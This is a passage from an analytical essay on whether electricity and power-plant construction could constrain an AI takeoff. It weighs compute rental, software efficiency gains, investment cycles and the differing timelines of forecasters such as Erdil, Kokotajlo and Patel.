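Renting compute from other companies is nearly as fast, and it is where a lot of money helps most. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had access to about 3 GW of AI capacity in 2025. Epoch AI put the total for all the world's AI chips at about 30 GW at the end of that year. The leading developer could therefore increase its compute several times over using chips that others have already connected to power.

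Renting from rivals doesn't increase the AI industry's total compute, but a takeoff could begin at a single company, and then the leader's gain would matter even if its rivals lost just as much. The argument about willingness to pay is therefore more convincing for one company than for the industry. The leader would still need to find owners willing to rent. Google or Meta might refuse at any price if they believed the compute would help a rival overtake them, and customers with long contracts might refuse to give up their chips.

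Outbidding factories and other ordinary electricity users is slower, because the developer then needs a data center near the electricity or a power line to carry it elsewhere. Even if a smelter shut down tomorrow, the developer couldn't use its power without chips and a data center to house them.

Better software could achieve far more than any of these. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If this applied equally to everything a lab does, one year of ordinary progress would be worth as much as tripling its power supply. Money can buy more researchers and experiments, but it can't guarantee discoveries. If AI systems make the discoveries, the developer is already on the software route, and much of its progress no longer depends on new power.

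AI could also help build the power supply faster. Grid studies, permit applications and engineering designs are mostly office work, and they cause much of the wait for a grid connection. AI that could do this work in days would save a lot of time if grid operators and regulators accepted the results. Public hearings would still take time, and AI couldn't overturn a town's vote against a data center.

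Robots could eventually help with the shortage of electricians, but someone has to manufacture them first. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Wiring a substation is much harder. Over the next two years, factory-built sections are a more realistic way to save labor, and developers can buy them now if the factories have spare capacity.

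### When every round needs more chips

If the software loop isn't strong enough, AI has to grow through a cycle of investment. Better AI earns more money, companies spend it on more chips and power, and the extra compute produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this cycle in their model and name power as one possible limit on compute growth.

The cycle can repeat more than once every four years, even with a four-year wait for a large gas plant, because companies can order the next plant long before the first one opens, as they do now. With accurate forecasts and enough factories, AI capacity could double every year even if every plant took four years to build.

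Companies don't know how much capacity they will need. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives the example of companies that plan for investment to grow by 30% a year but find that they want 40%. In 2030 they would want to build 20 GW more than they had planned for that year, and they would have needed to order the extra capacity in 2028. An accelerating takeoff would make this problem much worse, because plans based on past growth would always be too small.

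Higher bids for electricity wouldn't correct the mistake quickly. If AI suddenly became more useful, developers would immediately offer more for power, but for the first year almost all of the extra money would go as scarcity rent to people who already owned power plants, turbines on order or working data centers.

The claim that developers can get enough power by paying more for it is much more plausible for a slow takeoff than a fast one, because ten years is enough time to build new factories, power plants and power lines. But a slow takeoff also needs the most new power, since it can't rely on better software. A ten-year takeoff that increased AI's electricity use tenfold would need power plants on a scale that the forecasts for 2030 don't cover.

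### Does power explain why some people expect a longer wait?

Erdil expects a slower takeoff than the AI Futures Project does. Patel reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

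Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly on how likely a software-only explosion is, in which AI makes many orders of magnitude of progress with fixed compute and data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance in the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks that companies are close to automating AI research and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot.

Electricity plays little direct part in that disagreement. If software can drive the explosion, Kokotajlo's forecast doesn't need many new power plants, so evidence that turbines have sold out shouldn't change his mind much. Power delays are also too short to explain Erdil's later date. Even if they added four years, the longest typical wait for a large gas plant, removing them would only move his median from 2040 to 2036, still nine years after Kokotajlo's.

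Hardware has been part of Erdil's argument for longer timelines, though. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he and Tamay Besiroglu expected transformative AI in 2045 or later and emphasized the need for more hardware and for other innovations alongside AI. On that view, power matters a lot because compute has to keep growing for many years.

Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind also seems to have had little to do with electricity. At the start of 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. That November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027. He had seen AI progress rapidly in areas where answers are easy to check, and he concluded that automated research would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. That conclusion did not depend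 on a better supply of turbines or grid connections.

Electricity could matter more to who leads the takeoff than to when it starts. Davidson and colleagues expect a software-driven explosion to concentrate influence in one company or country, and one that involves the whole supply chain to spread it more widely. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay asks why China wouldn't win a long industrial race, since it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has been adding it over ten times as fast. China is behind in making advanced chips, a serious handicap in the next few years. If the takeoff takes until 2040, China has much longer to catch up, and its speed at building power plants becomes a much bigger advantage.
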